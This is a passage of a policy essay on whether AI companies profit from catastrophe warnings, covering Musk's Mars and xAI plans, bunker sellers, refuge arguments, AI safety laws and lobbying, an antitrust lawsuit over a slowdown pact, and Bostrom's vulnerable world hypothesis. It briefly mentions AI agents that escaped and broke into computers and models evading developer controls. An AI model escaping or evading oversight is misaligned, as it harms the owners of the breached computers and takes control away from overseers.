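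By that test, Mars is a poor private protection. Musk is 55, and nobody has set foot there. In February 2026 he said that SpaceX had shifted its focus to a city on the Moon, which might take less than ten years, while one on Mars would take more than twenty. The first settlers would depend on supplies from Earth for decades, so a disaster on Earth would kill them too. Even if the plan succeeds, it will mostly benefit people who are not yet born. It makes more sense as a backup for the species, which is how Musk describes it.

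A Mars settlement might not protect people from AI. Maureen Dowd reported in Vanity Fair in 2017 that Musk and Demis Hassabis had once talked at SpaceX's factory about their life's work. Musk said that people needed Mars partly as a refuge in case AI turned on humanity. Hassabis, amused, replied that AI would follow them there. Thiel told Ross Douthat the same story in 2025 and added that Musk went quiet.

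The objection is strong. Software can travel by radio, and a radio signal reaches Mars in 3 to 22 minutes. Every settler would depend on computers for air, water and heat, so a hostile AI could kill the people of a Martian city more easily than those of a village in Peru. Mars does offer protection against an asteroid or an engineered virus, because neither could easily cross the distance.

Musk heard the objection around 2012, before he helped found OpenAI and more than ten years before he started xAI. If he took it seriously, he has not been relying on Mars to protect him from his own AI. Starting AI companies fits better with AI developers' usual claim that the technology would be safer in their hands.

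Jeff Bezos, whom Naomi Klein mentions alongside Musk, gives a different reason for going into space. He wants to move heavy industry off Earth to keep the planet pleasant to live on. He has advised friends who want to move to Mars to spend a year on top of Mount Everest first, because he considers it a garden paradise compared with Mars. He is not proposing to leave Earth, though a critic may doubt that his rocket company will do it any good.

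SpaceX became an AI developer in February 2026, when it bought xAI in a deal that valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion. Musk mainly wanted to put data centres in orbit, where they could run on sunlight, because he expected AI to soon need more electricity than anyone could easily supply on the ground. SpaceX later sold shares to the public at a valuation of $1.77 trillion. Fortune (2026) reported that the sale made millionaires of thousands of current and former employees, including welders.

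Reuters reported in January 2026 that SpaceX had taken in $15 billion to $16 billion the year before, and that between 50% and 80% of it came from Starlink, which sells satellite internet access. Much of the rest came from government contracts and from launching other people's satellites. None of it came from selling places on Mars. A collapse that sent the rich fleeing to other planets would ruin SpaceX's business, because the company depends on customers on Earth.

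The dream of Mars still has commercial value, since it attracts engineers and makes investors patient. SpaceX's purchase of xAI is a better target for the escape argument than that dream is. xAI was spending far more than it earned, and the purchase let it draw on Starlink's income. Musk once recommended rockets as a way to escape dangerous AI. His rocket company now helps pay for building AI, and he hopes its rockets will carry AI computers into space.

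### Who sells protection

A shelter is an expense for the AI builder who buys it, though critics sometimes count shelters among the ways AI builders profit from disaster. Zuckerberg paid for his and will get nothing back from it unless something terrible happens. The sellers make money whether or not disaster comes.

Pollen lists Vivos, Rising S and the Oppidum among the largest bunker businesses. Vivos and Rising S offer luxury shelters for millions of dollars. The Oppidum, about 50 kilometres from Prague, covers 323,000 square feet and began in the early 1980s as a military complex, probably to shelter Communist officials in a nuclear war. The entrepreneur Jakub Zamrazil relaunched it in 2013 for the highest bidder, with swimming pools, wine cellars and artificial daylight. These businesses developed in response to fears of nuclear war and general collapse, and none of them builds AI.

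Ulrik Horn's company, Fonix, is more closely connected with the fear of AI. Horn worked in renewable energy before he began to worry about biological threats, especially "mirror life", organisms made from mirror images of the molecules in natural ones. Biologists fear that immune systems might fail to recognise such organisms, and Horn fears that AI could help people make them sooner. He offers ready-made shelters against pathogens from Stockholm for $39,000, and 不懂经 reports that he has taken advance orders. Horn profits from the fear of AI, but he has no influence over how fast anyone develops it.

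AI builders do sell other kinds of protection. Altman co-founded the company behind World, which scans people's irises so they can prove online that they are not bots. This service becomes more valuable as bots improve. In 2025 OpenAI led a $15 million investment in Red Queen Bio, a startup that works on defences against biological threats, including those that AI makes worse. AI companies also sell services that find security flaws other people's AI might exploit.

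When an AI company also sells protection against AI risks, it fits the accusation that the builders profit from a danger they increase more closely than any bunker does. Such protection is also more useful to the public, since a faster way to design vaccines protects many more people than a shelter on Kauai built for one family. The worry is that a company that profits from remedies has a little less reason to remove the cause. For now that business is tiny compared with the sale of AI itself, so it can't explain much of the hurry to build AI.

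### Refuges for humanity as a whole

Some researchers have defended shelters on unselfish grounds. In a 2008 chapter, "Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction", the economist Robin Hanson argued that a disaster that kills everyone is far worse than one that kills almost everyone, because it also prevents all future generations. A refuge could therefore be very valuable even if it saved very few people. Hanson thought that about 100 survivors might be enough. Since they would have to live without industry, he suggested filling the refuge with hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers, along with the tools they already use.

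Hanson's case rests partly on the statistics of disasters. For many kinds, the chance that one kills more than s people falls roughly in proportion to

s^(−α),

where a small α means that very large disasters are not much rarer than moderate ones. If α is below 1, the largest events account for most of the expected deaths. The political scientist Lars-Erik Cederman estimated α at about 0.4 for wars. With that value, disasters within a factor of ten of the largest possible one account for 1 − 10^(−0.6), or 75%, of all expected deaths. This is a good reason to prepare for the worst cases, although it means applying a pattern from past wars to events much larger than any in the record.

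Nick Beckstead, a philosopher then at Oxford, was more doubtful in a 2015 paper in the journal Futures, "How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?" He pointed out that the world already has many accidental refuges, including submarines, government and private bunkers, remote islands and peoples who avoid contact with outsiders. A new refuge makes a difference only if the disaster kills or cripples all of these groups but spares the refuge, and the refuge's occupants can then rebuild. Few disasters fit that description, and a hostile superintelligence is not one of them because it would not spare the refuge.

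On this view, Zuckerberg's shelter slightly improves humanity's chances, whatever he built it for. That is a fair point against critics who regard any bunker as a betrayal, but a refuge's effect on incentives depends on who gets in. An AI builder who pays for a refuge that saves only strangers has as much to lose from a disaster as before, so it creates no moral hazard. If the refuge includes a place for the builder, the builder has less to lose and therefore more incentive to take risks.

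Sam Bankman-Fried, who invested $500 million in Anthropic, founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. According to The Korea Daily, court filings from 2023 revealed a memo in which people at FTX's charitable foundation discussed buying the Pacific island nation of Nauru and building shelters there, in case an event killed between 50% and 99.99% of humanity. The stated purpose was to make sure that most effective altruists survived. They never carried out the plan. Even if 99.99% of people died, about 800,000 would still be alive elsewhere, many times the population of Nauru. The shelters would therefore have done far more for effective altruists than for the survival of humanity, unless nearly all the other survivors also died.

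## What AI companies asked of lawmakers and whom the rules favour

A law can protect an AI company by burdening its competitors. According to the capture argument, AI companies warn of catastrophe to obtain such laws. To prove this, critics would have to show what the public interest required, that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interests, and that the industry intentionally caused the shift.

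Critics therefore have to choose a standard before they can apply the test. A modest standard is that someone outside the company should check the most dangerous models, and that these checks should not keep out newcomers who pose little danger. Marc Andreessen would reject the outside checks and Eliezer Yudkowsky would consider the standard far too weak, but it is specific enough to compare with what companies asked for and what lawmakers passed.

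### Altman in Washington and OpenAI in Brussels

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that Congress should create an agency to license the most capable AI models and withdraw the licence from any company that broke its safety rules. He also recommended independent audits and said the rules should not slow startups or open-source developers. Eight days later, in London, he told reporters that OpenAI would try to comply with the European Union's AI Act but might leave Europe if it could not. He withdrew the threat within two days.

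OpenAI had already been lobbying against parts of the Act. Time reported in June 2023 that the company had sent European officials a seven-page paper in September 2022, two months before it released ChatGPT. The Act put its strictest duties on "high-risk" uses of AI, such as sorting job applicants, and some officials wanted to count general-purpose systems as high-risk too. OpenAI argued that GPT-3, its main language model at the time, was not in itself high-risk. The text that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 left general-purpose systems out of that category and gave their developers a shorter list of duties.

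The paper establishes what OpenAI wanted, and the text clearly moved towards it. Google and Microsoft had lobbied for much the same thing, so OpenAI's influence on the result is hard to measure. It is also debatable whether the public lost out, since the strictest duties suit a system built for one job better than a model with thousands of uses. This may be corrosive capture, in which an industry weakens the rules, but the case is unproven. It also doesn't fit the claim that companies use fear to get their way, because OpenAI argued in Brussels that its product was fairly safe.

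Altman's licensing proposal never became law, so it does not meet the test for capture, which requires a change in policy. By May 2025 he had changed his mind, and told another Senate committee that requiring companies to get government approval before releasing a model would be "disastrous". OpenAI had more competitors by then, so he had more reason to support licensing if his aim was to keep them out.

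### Whether the warnings weakened the EU AI Act

AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin group that studies automated decisions, makes a stronger claim about the Act. In *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) argues that AI executives draw attention to future catastrophes so that present harms, such as discrimination and deepfakes, look small. He compares this with cigarette makers, who answered evidence of harm by asking for more research. His main evidence is a September 2023 speech in which Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated the extinction statement and praised the voluntary rules that American companies had accepted. A few months later, he writes, she pushed to weaken much of the Act.

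The speech is good evidence that the statement reached the top of the Commission, but the claim is true only if the warnings also weakened the law. The negotiations ended in December 2023, just over six months after the statement, with a law that was broader in several ways than the Commission's 2021 proposal. It kept the duties on high-risk uses and added bans on software that guesses workers' or pupils' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons, and on the mass collection of faces from the internet to build recognition databases.

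The negotiators also added duties for developers of the most powerful general-purpose models that were not in the 2021 proposal. The law presumes that a model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Its developer must then test it, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The preamble mentions chemical and biological weapons and loss of human control among the dangers. If warnings of catastrophe had any effect here, they probably made the Act stricter for the companies that issued them.

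The most serious attempt to weaken the Act that autumn came from France, Germany and Italy, which proposed that developers of these models follow codes of conduct, at first without penalties for breaking them. They argued that strict rules would hurt European companies, and the campaign was driven more by fear of losing to America than by fear of extinction. Cédric O, a former French digital minister who advised the French developer Mistral, argued publicly that the law could kill the company.

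A later change fits Kayser-Bril's account better. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties on high-risk uses to December 2027 and August 2028, The National Law Review reported. Those duties cover most of the present harms he has in mind, while the duties on the largest models had applied since August 2025. But the Commission justified the delay by citing unfinished technical standards and the burden on European business. Kayser-Bril also says that American government documents from years like 2016 never listed societal collapse among AI's risks, but an October 2016 White House report did discuss superintelligent machines that might leave humans "extinct at worst", though it advised that such worries should have little effect on current policy.

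The claim therefore fails at the third step of the capture test. Companies wanted weaker rules, and some rules became weaker, but Kayser-Bril does not connect either fact to the warnings. He thinks executives probably didn't plan the story in a secret meeting, but noticed that it worked and kept telling it. That could explain the companies' publicity without explaining why the law changed.

### California's first bill

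SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in August 2024, gave American AI developers their first serious chance to support a binding safety law. It covered models whose training cost more than $100 million and took more than 10^26 calculations. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down and hire outside auditors. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or of at least $500 million in damage, and it would have allowed the state to sue them.

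OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. OpenAI told Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote it, that such rules should come from the federal government and that the bill would drive talent out of California. Anthropic first asked for changes, including the removal of penalties that could apply before any harm had occurred. After Wiener made some of the changes, Dario Amodei wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, though he was not certain. Elon Musk supported the bill, although it would have covered a company he owned. Andreessen's firm campaigned against it on behalf of startups, though few of them could have afforded to train a $100 million model.

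Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest models could give people a false sense of security, because smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

OpenAI opposed SB 1047, although the bill was much milder than the licence Altman had requested and left small companies alone. If the builders' warnings were a bid for regulation, one would have expected them to welcome the bill. OpenAI's opposition therefore counts heavily against the usual form of the capture argument and in favour of O'Sullivan's view that companies want minimal regulation. By the standard above, Newsom's veto moved policy away from the public interest, because the bill required outside checks and would have burdened few newcomers. But Nancy Pelosi and several well-known computer scientists also opposed it, and Newsom's objection was not absurd. Although the companies'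 intent is clear, we don't know how much their lobbying influenced him.

### Who has duties under SB 53

Wiener's second bill, SB 53, became law in September 2025. It dropped the shutdown requirement and the ban on releasing dangerous models, and relied mostly on disclosure. An earlier draft had required outside audits from 2030, but the final text did not. Anthropic endorsed the bill. OpenAI asked California to accept compliance with European or federal arrangements instead, which would have left the state with little of its own to enforce.

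The law applies to a "frontier developer", a company that uses more than 10^26 calculations to train a model. An Nvidia H100, a common chip for training AI, can do about 10^15 calculations a second, and perhaps 40% of that in practice. Reaching the threshold therefore takes

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 seconds

of chip time, or about 69 million hours. At a rental price of $2 an hour, that comes to roughly $140 million. Newer chips make it cheaper, so the threshold will catch more companies as hardware improves unless legislators raise it. Europe's threshold of 10^25 is ten times lower, about $14 million on the same assumptions.

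As a rough rule, training a language model takes six calculations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token (a piece of text it learns from). DeepSeek-V3, the Chinese model that alarmed American investors around the start of 2025, used 37 billion parameters for each token and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens. Its training therefore took about 3.3 × 10^24 calculations, about a thirtieth of California's threshold. A small company could have built a model good enough to frighten the leading companies without the law applying to it.

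The heavier duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", meaning a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The table shows how both thresholds apply to four hypothetical companies.

| Company | Calculations used in training | Yearly revenue | Duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Startup that builds an app on Claude | None | $20 million | None |
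| Startup that trains a model like DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | $20 million | None |
| New laboratory with wealthy investors | 2 × 10^26 | $20 million | Publish basic facts about each new model, report serious incidents, make no false statements about catastrophic risk |
| Established laboratory | 2 × 10^26 | $10 billion | All of these, plus publish and follow a safety framework, assess catastrophic risks, and report to the state on risks from internal use; fines of up to $1 million per violation |

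The exemption is less complete than Amodei suggested when he defended it, because the new laboratory in the third row still has some duties. But these are light, and the fines apply only to large developers. A startup that adapts someone else's open model is covered only if it uses that much computing power itself.

Under Steven Salop and David Scheffman's condition, a rule benefits a dominant firm only if it raises small rivals' marginal costs by more than it raises the dominant firm's average cost. SB 53 adds no costs for companies below its thresholds, so the condition cannot hold for them. Companies just above $500 million in revenue would spend a larger share of it on compliance than the leaders would. If compliance cost $20 million, as in the earlier invented example, that would be 4% of revenue at $500 million and 0.03% at $65 billion. The true cost of publishing a few documents is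 surely much lower, particularly for companies that already had voluntary safety policies.

SB 53 is therefore not an example of AI companies using regulation to exclude rivals. The largest companies seem to have been able to accept it because it required little they weren't already doing, a strategy that a former congressional staff member described to Wei and colleagues. The lack of an audit requirement would count as weak capture if someone showed that company lobbying had removed it.

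### How New York's law became weaker

The best evidence that industry changed a safety law comes from New York. In June 2025 the state's legislature passed the RAISE Act, which applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train their largest models. It banned them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of serious harm, and allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

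Technology companies and investors lobbied Governor Kathy Hochul to reject or rewrite the bill. She signed it in December on condition that legislators amend it to resemble California's law. The agreed version replaced the spending threshold with a revenue threshold of $500 million, cut the fines to $1 million and $3 million, and dropped the ban on releasing dangerous models. But it kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, compared with 15 days in California.

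Daniel Carpenter has suggested using the statutes a legislature passes as a proxy for the public interest, and the legislature had passed a version of RAISE. After companies asked for changes, the law moved from that version towards what they wanted. The case for capture is incomplete only on causation, because Hochul may also have wanted the two states' rules to match. RAISE is probably a case of weak corrosive capture, since the law still does some good.

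In June 2025 Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark criticised the RAISE bill's broad definitions and said that its fines could hurt smaller companies, even though the bill applied only from $100 million of computing power. By June 2026 Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* listed RAISE among the laws that Anthropic had helped to pass, along with SB 53 and a similar law in Illinois. The law Amodei praised differed slightly from the bill Clark criticised, so their statements can both be true.

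### What a licence would do to a small rival

In the same essay, Amodei argued that disclosure was no longer enough. He wanted a system modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. A government agency, or private inspectors it authorised, would test every model above a threshold of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or withdraw a model that failed. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that Anthropic would be accused of wanting strict rules to lock in its own dominance.

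A rule that requires permission to release a model can hurt a newcomer by delaying its first sales, which SB 53 cannot do. Suppose a new laboratory has $200 million and spends $20 million a month. If inspectors take six months to approve its first model, it spends $120 million, or 60% of its money, before it sells anything. An established company with $10 billion in yearly revenue takes in $5 billion over the same six months from models the inspectors have already approved.

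An exemption also helps less under licensing. It protects people who train small models or build apps, but a company that wants to challenge the leaders eventually has to train a model above the threshold, which requires the regulator's permission. A licence could therefore leave thousands of AI startups unharmed and still protect the leaders from the few that could challenge them. Fast deadlines, published tests and a right of appeal would reduce the problem. Amodei asks for safeguards against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions, but these would not speed up approval.

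None of this shows that he wants to exclude anyone. A regulator that can block a dangerous model will always delay some safe ones, and someone who sincerely feared engineered germs would accept that delay. No such law exists yet, so there is no policy to test for regulatory capture.

### Pre-emption and the money behind it

Many AI companies have worked harder to stop state AI laws than to write them. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to exempt companies from state AI rules if they voluntarily cooperated with the federal government. Amodei publicly opposed the ten-year block on state AI laws that the Senate rejected that July. In December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states that kept them. Congress had still not passed an AI safety law by November 2026.

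Supporters of pre-emption mostly argued that fifty sets of rules would crush startups and let China take the lead. The argument about startups is reasonable for rules that apply to small companies, but SB 53 and RAISE barely affect them. Overriding those two laws without replacing them would mainly have freed the largest developers from their requirements. By the standard above, the campaign attempted corrosive capture, which failed in Congress and partly succeeded with the president.

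Both sides also put money into elections. The figures below are sums that groups had raised or companies had committed, so final spending may differ.

| Group | Main funders | Sum | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Andreessen's firm; Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife; other investors | $125 million raised in 2025 | A single, light national rule in place of state laws |
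| Two Meta political groups | Meta | $65 million committed by February 2026 | Candidates in state elections who favour the AI industry |
| Public First Action | Anthropic, among others | $20 million from Anthropic in February 2026 | Safety and transparency rules; no pre-emption without a federal standard |

Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, a congressional candidate who had sponsored the RAISE Act. By late February 2026 it had spent more than $1 million against him, while a group linked to Public First Action had committed $450,000 to support him.

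Leading the Future alone raised about six times what Anthropic gave. If the industry were using risk warnings to win favourable rules, most of its money should have gone to politicians who take those warnings seriously, but most of it went to their opponents. Anthropic's gift still doesn't prove that its motives are pure. The $20 million it gave was about one day's revenue at the rate Amodei had reported in October 2025, and a company can also buy goodwill among voters who worry about AI.

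### Anthropic's private draft

In October 2026 Politico obtained a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and *imminent* risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. The draft did not list automated AI research, the fourth danger in Amodei's June essay. Laboratories could pay their own evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the result.

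The draft also differed from Anthropic's recent public position. In June the company had urged Congress not to block state rules unless it passed a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks (Sunil, 2026, *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations*). The draft would have overridden some state laws in return for a federal power that officials could rarely use, because an imminent risk is hard to prove before a model's release, when nobody yet has the access needed to make a weapon with it.

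Anthropic's leaked draft bill infuriated people who wanted stricter rules. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, quotes the phrase "viscerally angry" and reports their complaint that the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop. Anthropic promised to revise it. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, said that policymakers had asked what its published ideas would look like as a bill, and that the draft left out some things the company wanted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, accepted that nobody opens a negotiation with their ideal law. He objected that the draft would become the starting point, and that Anthropic seemed content with a compromise he found unacceptable.

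His objection is persuasive, because lobbyists normally ask for more than they expect to get, and a company that wanted a strong regulator would have no reason to start by asking for a weak one. Six weeks later, Amodei took a firmer line in his second essay on pacing. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes and agrees with, Amodei wrote that a federal law should mostly set minimum requirements, that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that obeying the federal law should not protect a company from being sued.

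The draft would not have excluded small rivals, and nothing in Politico's account suggests that Anthropic designed it to. Its high bar for blocking would have helped every large developer, including OpenAI and Google. The draft has not become law, so it cannot be regulatory capture, but it is the clearest case of a company that loudly warned the public about AI risk while privately seeking gentler rules. OpenAI's lobbying in Brussels was similar. Publicity seems to have done some good, since Anthropic's position moved closer to its critics' after the leak.

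### The request for an antitrust waiver

Amodei's September 2026 essay on slowing down also raised a legal problem. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to improve products more slowly looks very much like one. Amodei therefore asked the government to mediate, or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (quoted in Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026).

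The objection that this would create a cartel is serious. Suppose four companies each spend $10 billion a year on training, mainly to keep up with one another. If they all halve that spending, their ranking stays the same and each saves $5 billion, while customers wait longer for better models. A company that cut its spending alone would save as much but lose customers. So even executives who cared nothing about safety would have good reason to want the agreement. Amodei himself wrote that coordination would allow more safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". That is a sensible way to persuade rivals, but it also describes what a cartel offers its members.

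However, a cartel is profitable only if outsiders can't take its customers. Meta, Mistral and the Chinese developers would welcome a slowdown by the four leaders alone. The agreement threatens competition when a government imposes the limit on everyone, including companies still catching up. Anyone who grants a waiver should therefore ask whether the limit applies only to the leaders, and whether the companies may discuss anything besides safety.

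David Sacks rejected the request within a day. In posts quoted in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026), he told the companies to stop pretending that antitrust law had to be suspended "so you can form a cartel", and to stop demanding an approval process that would replace product liability. He wrote that the easiest way not to build superintelligence "is for you to agree not to ...".

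But the Sherman Act might punish an agreement between rivals not to build a product. Sacks's advice works only if each company decides separately, and each would then worry that the others will carry on. His preference for liability is reasonable for ordinary harms. Constantin notes that from 9 December 2026 European law will also treat software as a product whose maker can be liable without having been careless. Liability does much less for a disaster so large that the responsible company could not pay.

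An antitrust exemption would be no easier to get in Europe. Constantin (2026) explains in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that the European Commission stopped granting exemptions to individual agreements in 2004, so a company there has to judge for itself whether an agreement is lawful. America does have some precedents. Under the Defense Production Act, officials can approve and supervise voluntary agreements between competitors, who then have a defence against antitrust claims. The government used this power in 2020 to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic. An agreement of this kind would suit Amodei's purpose better than a simple waiver, because officials would be present when the companies met.

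### Buist v. Anthropic

Four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI on 18 September, six days after the essay. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow down and so reduced the value of paid subscriptions, and they want to represent subscribers across the country. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that they seek triple damages and an order to end the agreement. They say the deal was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", and they have no leaked emails or secret witnesses.

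The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as the offer and his rivals' replies as acceptance. They also use his request for a waiver as evidence that he knew the plan was legally risky. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for a waiver, and the next day his policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Lehane's statement may be the most useful to the plaintiffs, because executives who only praise an essay have not clearly agreed to do anything.

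The companies cannot easily defend themselves by pointing to the danger. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a professional society that had banned engineers from bidding against each other on price. The society argued that competition would lead to cheap and unsafe buildings. The court refused to consider this defence, reasoning that the Sherman Act assumes competition is good and leaves exceptions to Congress. If judges apply that reasoning to AI, a sincere fear of extinction would not excuse an agreement to slow down.

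American courts have held since 1961 that companies may jointly lobby for a law even if they want it in order to hurt competitors. According to Fortune, the plaintiffs accept this and do not object to the companies asking Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption. An AI company's attempt to capture a regulator would therefore usually be legal, although a private agreement among four of them to be careful might not be.

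As plaintiffs, the subscribers will probably find it hardest to prove that anyone slowed down. METR found that Anthropic had sped up, so the subscribers would have to show that it would have progressed even faster without the agreement.

They do not need to prove that the fear was fake, and they don't try to. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said that AI "could kill us all" if powerful companies controlled its safety through private agreements. The waiver does not meet the capture test because nobody has granted it, and President Trump rejected the calls for regulation that came with it. The request could be explained by a wish to act as a cartel or by honest concern about AI's dangers, and the terms of any future waiver would be much better evidence of which one mattered.

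### A lawsuit built on the leaders' warnings

On 12 November 2026 four nonprofit groups, including the consumer organisation Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and a SpaceX subsidiary in a San Francisco court. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or releasing new models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). The Buist plaintiffs want to prevent such a halt.

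Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) draws most of its opening argument from statements by the defendants' leaders. It quotes Altman's 2015 warnings, Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", Musk on "summoning the demon", a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity", and Anthropic's warning to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe. The plaintiffs say that the defendants are, unfortunately, "not wrong" about the danger.

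The plaintiffs overstate one of these quotations when they write that Altman prepares for survival because AI might attack. An AI attack is only one of three disasters mentioned in the New Yorker profile they cite.

California's unfair competition law lets private groups sue over unlawful business practices if they have lost money or property. The plaintiffs say they had to divert staff and money from other work to deal with the dangers of AI. The state's supreme court accepted this kind of loss in a 2023 case about a health insurer. The plaintiffs accuse the companies of endangering public health and of interfering with other people's property, such as the computers that escaped AI agents broke into. The break-ins are probably their strongest evidence because they have already happened, while a judge may well think the chance of extinction is a matter for legislators.

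The suit makes it harder to regard the warnings as risk-free publicity. Opponents can quote in court what Altman wrote about extinction in 2015, and a lawyer who cared only about protecting the company would now advise executives to stop saying such things. A company that wanted to benefit from fear would have to weigh that benefit against the risk that a judge accepts its warnings as true. The risk may be small, since the case is only weeks old and the request is extreme. But a cynical executive would have been safer playing down the danger, as Mark Zuckerberg mostly did, although he is a defendant too.

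The two lawsuits would be compatible if both succeeded. A court order is not an agreement between competitors, so the companies could obey it without breaking the Sherman Act, and none of them would have to trust the others to stop. But the order would bind only the five companies and their affiliates, so Mistral and the Chinese developers could keep training new models.

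## Whether catastrophic risk is a reason to restrict who controls AI

Even if the builders are right about the danger, it doesn't automatically follow that only a few people should control AI, still less that the builders should be those people. The full argument for that conclusion has four steps:

1. Advanced AI could let a small group cause a catastrophe.
2. The more groups have such AI, the likelier it is that one of them will cause a catastrophe.
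3. So only a few should have it.
4. We are the right few.

Marc Andreessen doesn't believe AI poses a catastrophic risk, so he rejects the argument that this risk justifies restricting who controls it. Many people who do believe in the risk, including some founders of AI companies, have had trouble accepting that it justifies such restrictions.

### Bostrom's case for stronger control

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom hypothesises that the urn contains at least one.

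Bostrom's main example is an alternative history of the atomic bomb. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. He imagines that anyone could instead set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. Physics students would soon work out how, and no government could confiscate all the glass. Extortionists, nihilists and people who just wanted to see what would happen would destroy many cities.

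In Bostrom's account, such a technology would devastate civilisation because of three features of the present world. States can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from committing terrible crimes. Governments can't reliably solve global problems together. People's motives vary so widely that a few, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

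Bostrom doesn't expect anyone to change human motives enough to prevent a catastrophe, so his general solution is much stronger policing and global governance. He imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI monitors the recordings, and officers step in when something looks suspicious. It would cost about $140 per person a year, which is less than 1% of world output. A strong global authority would ensure that every country took part.

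This would concentrate far more power than any AI company has publicly asked for. But Bostrom doesn't conclude that anyone should build it. He calls his hypothesis an open question and warns that surveillance could protect despots, and that a world government in the wrong hands might never lose power. He concludes only that the danger is one reason for stronger control, and that people must weigh it against other reasons that his paper leaves aside.

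Bostrom also doesn't specify who should be in charge. His hypothesis is equally compatible with strong international institutions and a single superpower that could impose safety on everyone else.

### How the danger grows with the number of holders

If n people or groups each have an independent probability p of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one of them does is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

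The term (1 − p)^n is the chance that all of them refrain. It shrinks towards zero as n grows, however small p is.

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, cite an estimate that 30,000 people have the skill and equipment to create new pathogens. They expect AI assistants to increase that number by orders of magnitude. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would act to destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves. If the figure is one in a million, there is a 3% chance that the 30,000 include at least one such person. With a hundred times as many capable people, the chance is 95%.

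In 1995 members of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, hoping to bring about the end of the world, released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring 5,800. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei argues that even if the wish to kill as many people as possible is extremely rare, "it only has to materialize once". He says that by mid-2025 Anthropic's measurements suggested AI models might be doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in some areas relevant to making biological weapons.

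Well-meaning developers could also cause a catastrophe. Suppose 20 laboratories have each built a model that would be dangerous to publish, and each independently has a 5% chance of wrongly judging its model safe. The chance that at least one publishes is 64%. Bostrom and others call this problem the unilateralist's curse. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the least cautious group may decide the outcome for everyone.

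These results depend heavily on p, which nobody knows. The essay *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* objects that few people want to cause a global catastrophe. If one person in a billion would do it, the chance that 3 million capable people include at least one falls from 95% to 0.3%. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, is also sceptical that technology is making the world steadily more vulnerable. Amodei thinks the best objection is that people who want to kill at random are often too disturbed to follow instructions for months. He calls this "very flimsy protection", which seems fair when millions of lives could be lost.

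The formula also counts every holder as a possible attacker and none as a defender. Amodei thinks attackers have the advantage in biology, because germs spread by themselves while people have to organise vaccination. In cybersecurity, he thinks defenders have some hope of keeping up. The argument for restricting AI's help is therefore stronger for pathogens than for hacking.

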